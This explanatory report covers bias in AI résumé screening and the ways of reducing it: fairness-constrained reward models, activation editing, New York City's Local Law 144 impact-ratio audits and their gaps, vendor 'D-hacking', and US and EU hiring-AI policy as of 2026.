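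A model that screens résumés might show no bias in response to names but still show it in response to less obvious clues. Karvonen and Marks tested this by removing names and adding membership of a college's alumni network. Their models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Covert bias in a screener can therefore favour Black applicants as well as disadvantage them, and removing names won't reliably prevent it.

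### Putting fairness into the reward model

If raters' preferences are biased, the reward model can learn the bias and pass it to the policy. Choi and colleagues try to prevent this with Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), which adds fairness constraints to the reward model's training.

In its simplest form, FARO adapts demographic parity. For each group *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer the raters preferred. The constraint limits the difference between groups:

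|*q*₁ − *q*ᵢ| ≤ *γ*ᵢ

Suppose the average is 80% for questions about men and 70% for questions about women, and the employer tolerates a gap of 2 points. The gap is then 8 points over the limit. Training adds a penalty for this excess to the ordinary prediction error, and raises the penalty as long as the gap stays over the limit. Two other versions adapt equalised odds and counterfactual fairness, though the counterfactual version only equalises groups within categories such as age or education and needs no causal model.

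Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation is small if training runs for long enough and every group has enough data. The part of the violation that depends on data shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving that part takes four times as many examples from that group. They also present a proof that a policy trained on the constrained reward is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small margin of error.

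They tested the method on three small language models, using BBQ, the benchmark of questions about stereotypes. The table gives the bias score for questions whose text doesn't contain enough information to answer them. A lower score is better.

| | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
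| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and any drop in accuracy was smaller than 2 percentage points. But the tests compared the reward model with the original language model, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data. The reward model also chose among ready-made answers, so the tests did not check whether a policy trained with it would be fairer too. No test involved résumés, and in Wu and colleagues' experiments the models that did best on BBQ tended to segregate the villages most.

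### What equal agreement with raters leaves out

FARO makes the reward model predict raters' preferences equally well for each group. If the raters are prejudiced, the model can predict their prejudiced preferences equally well for each group.

Suppose raters always prefer "interview" for a man and "reject" for an equally qualified woman. An ordinary reward model learns the first preference better than the second. It gives "interview" 2 points more than "reject" for men, and 0.5 points less for women. The starting policy interviews half of each group, and *β* is 1.

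| | Agreement with raters, men / women | Interview rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 88% / 62% | 88% / 38% |
| Reward model with equal agreement | 88% / 88% | 88% / 12% |

The constrained model meets the fairness standard perfectly, but the gap in interview rates grows from 50 to 76 percentage points. The model could also have reached equal agreement and narrowed the gap by predicting the preferences about men less well, but this would have increased its prediction error. The proof about policies assumes that a smaller violation in the reward always leads to a smaller one in the policy. This example breaks that assumption if violation in the policy is measured by the difference in interview rates.

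Choi and colleagues allow the constraint to refer to either the people a question is about or the people asking it. With a screening tool, the recruiter asks the questions, so a reward model that served male and female recruiters equally well could still treat male and female applicants differently.

An alternative is to act on the model's decisions more directly. Karvonen and Marks did this by editing the internal numbers, called activations, that a model computes as it reads. They found the direction in which the activations for Black and white people differed most on average, and another for men and women. The edit replaces an applicant's position along each direction with the midpoint between the two groups:

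*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the direction and *b* is the midpoint. If men average 3 along the gender direction and women average 1, the edit sets every applicant's value along that direction to 2.

In four open models, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and typically to less than 1, even with the company details that had made written instructions ineffective. It also reduced bias from college names, although the researchers had found the directions using other data. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer using a commercial chatbot doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks applied it only to race and gender, so it is unclear whether it would remove a penalty for age.

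## New York City's bias audits and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish impact ratios, which show how the software's results differ by sex and race. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, becoming the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law's aim as combating discrimination in hiring.

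### What the law covers

The law applies to automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to give candidates a score, category, recommendation or ranking. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this definition. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's decision. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight therefore seems to fall outside the law, even though the law may cover another employer's use of the same software.

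A covered tool needs a new audit every year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although the employer hires the auditor. The employer must post a summary on its website, giving the source of the data and each group's number of applicants, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, but it doesn't have to offer them another way to be assessed.

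Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so they can detect some subgroup gaps that don't show up in averages.

### Tools that select and tools that score

For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.98.

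Some tools only produce scores, and their vendors may not know how many people each employer goes on to interview. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group above that median:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate

An employer that interviews only the top few candidates can produce a much larger gap than this ratio suggests. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but the men's average is 0.28 standard deviations higher.

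| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.80 |
| Score in the top 10% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 0.61 |

The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.80, but at a firm that interviewed the top-scoring tenth of applicants, women would be 61% as likely as men to get an interview.

Because ratios for small groups are unstable, the rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example of a tool that selects people, Native American women are the only combined race and sex group with a ratio below 0.8. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The summary would still have to include their selection rate, from which a reader could calculate the ratio.

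### What a good ratio can miss

The law doesn't require evidence that a tool can identify good employees, so a tool that chose candidates at random would tend to pass the audit. The audit also covers only the stage at which the employer uses the tool, so it doesn't show who saw the advert or who gets the jobs. The law doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In the city's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

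Auditors and employers also have considerable discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may exclude some historical data, such as certain periods, if the employer discloses this. The rules also let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) discuss further problems with data reliability and demographic coverage that they met while building their firm's audit software.

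### When pooling reverses the result

An audit can combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling gives auditors larger samples, but the rule doesn't require separate figures for each job, and combining jobs can reverse the disparity found within each one.

Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs.

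| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 32 of 100 (32%) | 51 of 100 (51%) | 1.59 |

Women are three-quarters as likely as men to advance in each job, which would fail the four-fifths rule in both. When the two jobs are pooled, however, women have the higher selection rate. The published summary would give women an impact ratio of 1.00 and men 0.63, as if the tool disadvantaged men. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get.

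Pooling jobs can also create a gap between men and women even when the tool treats them alike within each job, just as combining a weak and a strong hiring year did in an earlier example.

An auditor could avoid both errors by calculating the ratio for each job and then averaging the results. Jobs A and B each have a ratio of 0.75, so any weighted average would also be 0.75. But many jobs have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, which is one reason to pool the data.

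### Few employers publish audits

In October and November 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, searching as a job seeker might and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice about using a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the labour market may differ.

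These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not be using a covered tool, and outsiders have no way to check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

Some employers may be reading the definition too narrowly. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring tools, on employers who argue that their tool is not covered because it "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". A tool can be covered without entirely replacing people if its output carries more weight than any other factor.

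A later search found more audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, but they found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Another employer removed a posted report that included ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though its reasons are unknown.

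Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio could serve as evidence in one. The public audits may therefore be a selected sample, much as performance records cover only the people who were hired. The evidence fits the idea that employers withhold bad results but does not prove it, since employers with better tools may also be more willing to have them audited.

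### The comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one.

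According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Wright and colleagues had described this gap, which makes an employer that publishes nothing harder to find than one that publishes a poor ratio.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. Algorithmic decision-making is among the department's priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated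 hiring tools. It remains uncertain how much of the extra capacity will go to hiring audits.

### The ratio as a design target

An audit measures a finished tool, but a vendor can also use the impact ratio to decide which tool to build. The best-documented example is Pymetrics, a company that assessed job candidates with short computer games. A client's successful employees played the games, and Pymetrics trained a model to recognise candidates with similar results. It then tested the model on people whose sex and race it knew. If the model failed the four-fifths rule, Pymetrics adjusted it and tested it again before giving it to the client. This amounts to optimising under a constraint:

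find the most accurate model for which every impact ratio is at least 0.8

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) examined Pymetrics' software and concluded that it carried out the test as the company had described. Few vendors had let outside researchers inspect their systems. Pymetrics argues that the test catches a disparity before it affects any candidate. The constraint also limits how closely a model trained on current staff can reproduce their make-up.

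However, the audit did not examine whether the games predicted performance at work, so a model could pass and still be of little use for choosing staff. The people in the company's test sample might also differ from those who apply for a particular job. Pymetrics funded the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, a paper about the conference where the audit appeared, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) raised the wider problem of companies paying for evaluations of their own products. Wilson and colleagues argue that companies need some incentive to open their systems to auditors, and propose ways to protect an audit's independence when a company cooperates.

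A fixed threshold also gives a vendor no reason to go beyond it. Suppose a company can choose among three models.

| | Accuracy | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80.0% | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| Model 3 | 78.8% | 0.97 |

The constraint rules out the first model and selects the second. Most employers that care about equal treatment would probably give up another 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for the third, but nothing in the objective favours it.

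### Searching until a model passes

A company that tries many models may find one that passes by luck. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this *D-hacking*, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the one that happens to be statistically significant.

Suppose a company builds 20 models, each of which would select 40% of men and 28% of women in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.70. It tests each model on 400 men and 400 women. Each model has about a 9% chance of reaching 0.80 by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one model would reach 0.80 would be about 85%. Testing every model on the same people would make the results more alike and lower this figure, but a lucky pass would still be more likely than with a single model. If the company chose a model that passed this way, its ratio would probably fall back to about 0.70 on new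 applicants.

Yet searching among models is also one of the best ways to reduce discrimination. Emily Black, who co-wrote the warning about D-hacking, argues this with Koepke and other colleagues in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). For most prediction problems, developers can build many models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. A company that takes the first accurate model it finds may impose a disparity that serves no business purpose. Black and colleagues therefore argue that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model.

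The two arguments are compatible, because a company can search on one set of data and test its final choice on another. Local Law 144 partly provides for the second test. Once a tool has been in use long enough, the auditor must use records of how it treated real applicants, so a model that passed by luck during development would probably get a worse ratio in a later audit. This protection is weaker for a new tool, because an employer may audit it with test data. The employer also does not have to disclose how many models the vendor tried.

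### Other duties to measure in December 2026

American federal policy has moved away from measuring differences in outcomes between groups. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, someone who challenges a hiring practice must show that it directly caused the unequal outcome, and must identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and produce a smaller gap. The employer need only show that its practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

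The second requirement makes the search for less discriminatory models more important. To win, a rejected applicant may have to show that such a model exists, but usually only the vendor has the data needed to build one.

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims. Employers therefore still have a reason to know their ratios. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that finds a gap and changes its tool to close it might now be accused of making the change because of race. The Civil Rights Act already forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or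 sex. Choosing in advance a model that applies the same rule to everyone is arguably different, but the opinion makes that argument riskier to rely on.

On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted to withdraw its selection guidelines and to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. The reports, known as EEO-1 data, date from 1966 (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). New York City's rule defines its groups by reference to the EEO-1 form, so ending the reports may leave some doubt about the definition unless the city lists the groups in its own rule.

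The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* creates no general duty to audit. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes it as a test of whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims under state law. Any measurement would happen within the case, where the applicants would need evidence that the software caused the outcomes they are challenging. An audit under Local Law 144 would provide no evidence about their age claims. Because Workday supplies many employers, statistics that combined their records could also have the pooling problem.

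The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that, since January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it. Unlike New York City's law, the amendments do not prescribe a ratio.

The European Union's AI Act classes software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and must state how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Where appropriate, they must also describe how it performs for particular groups. The Act covers accuracy, which New York's law omits, but it sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to publish selection rates by group. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November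 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.
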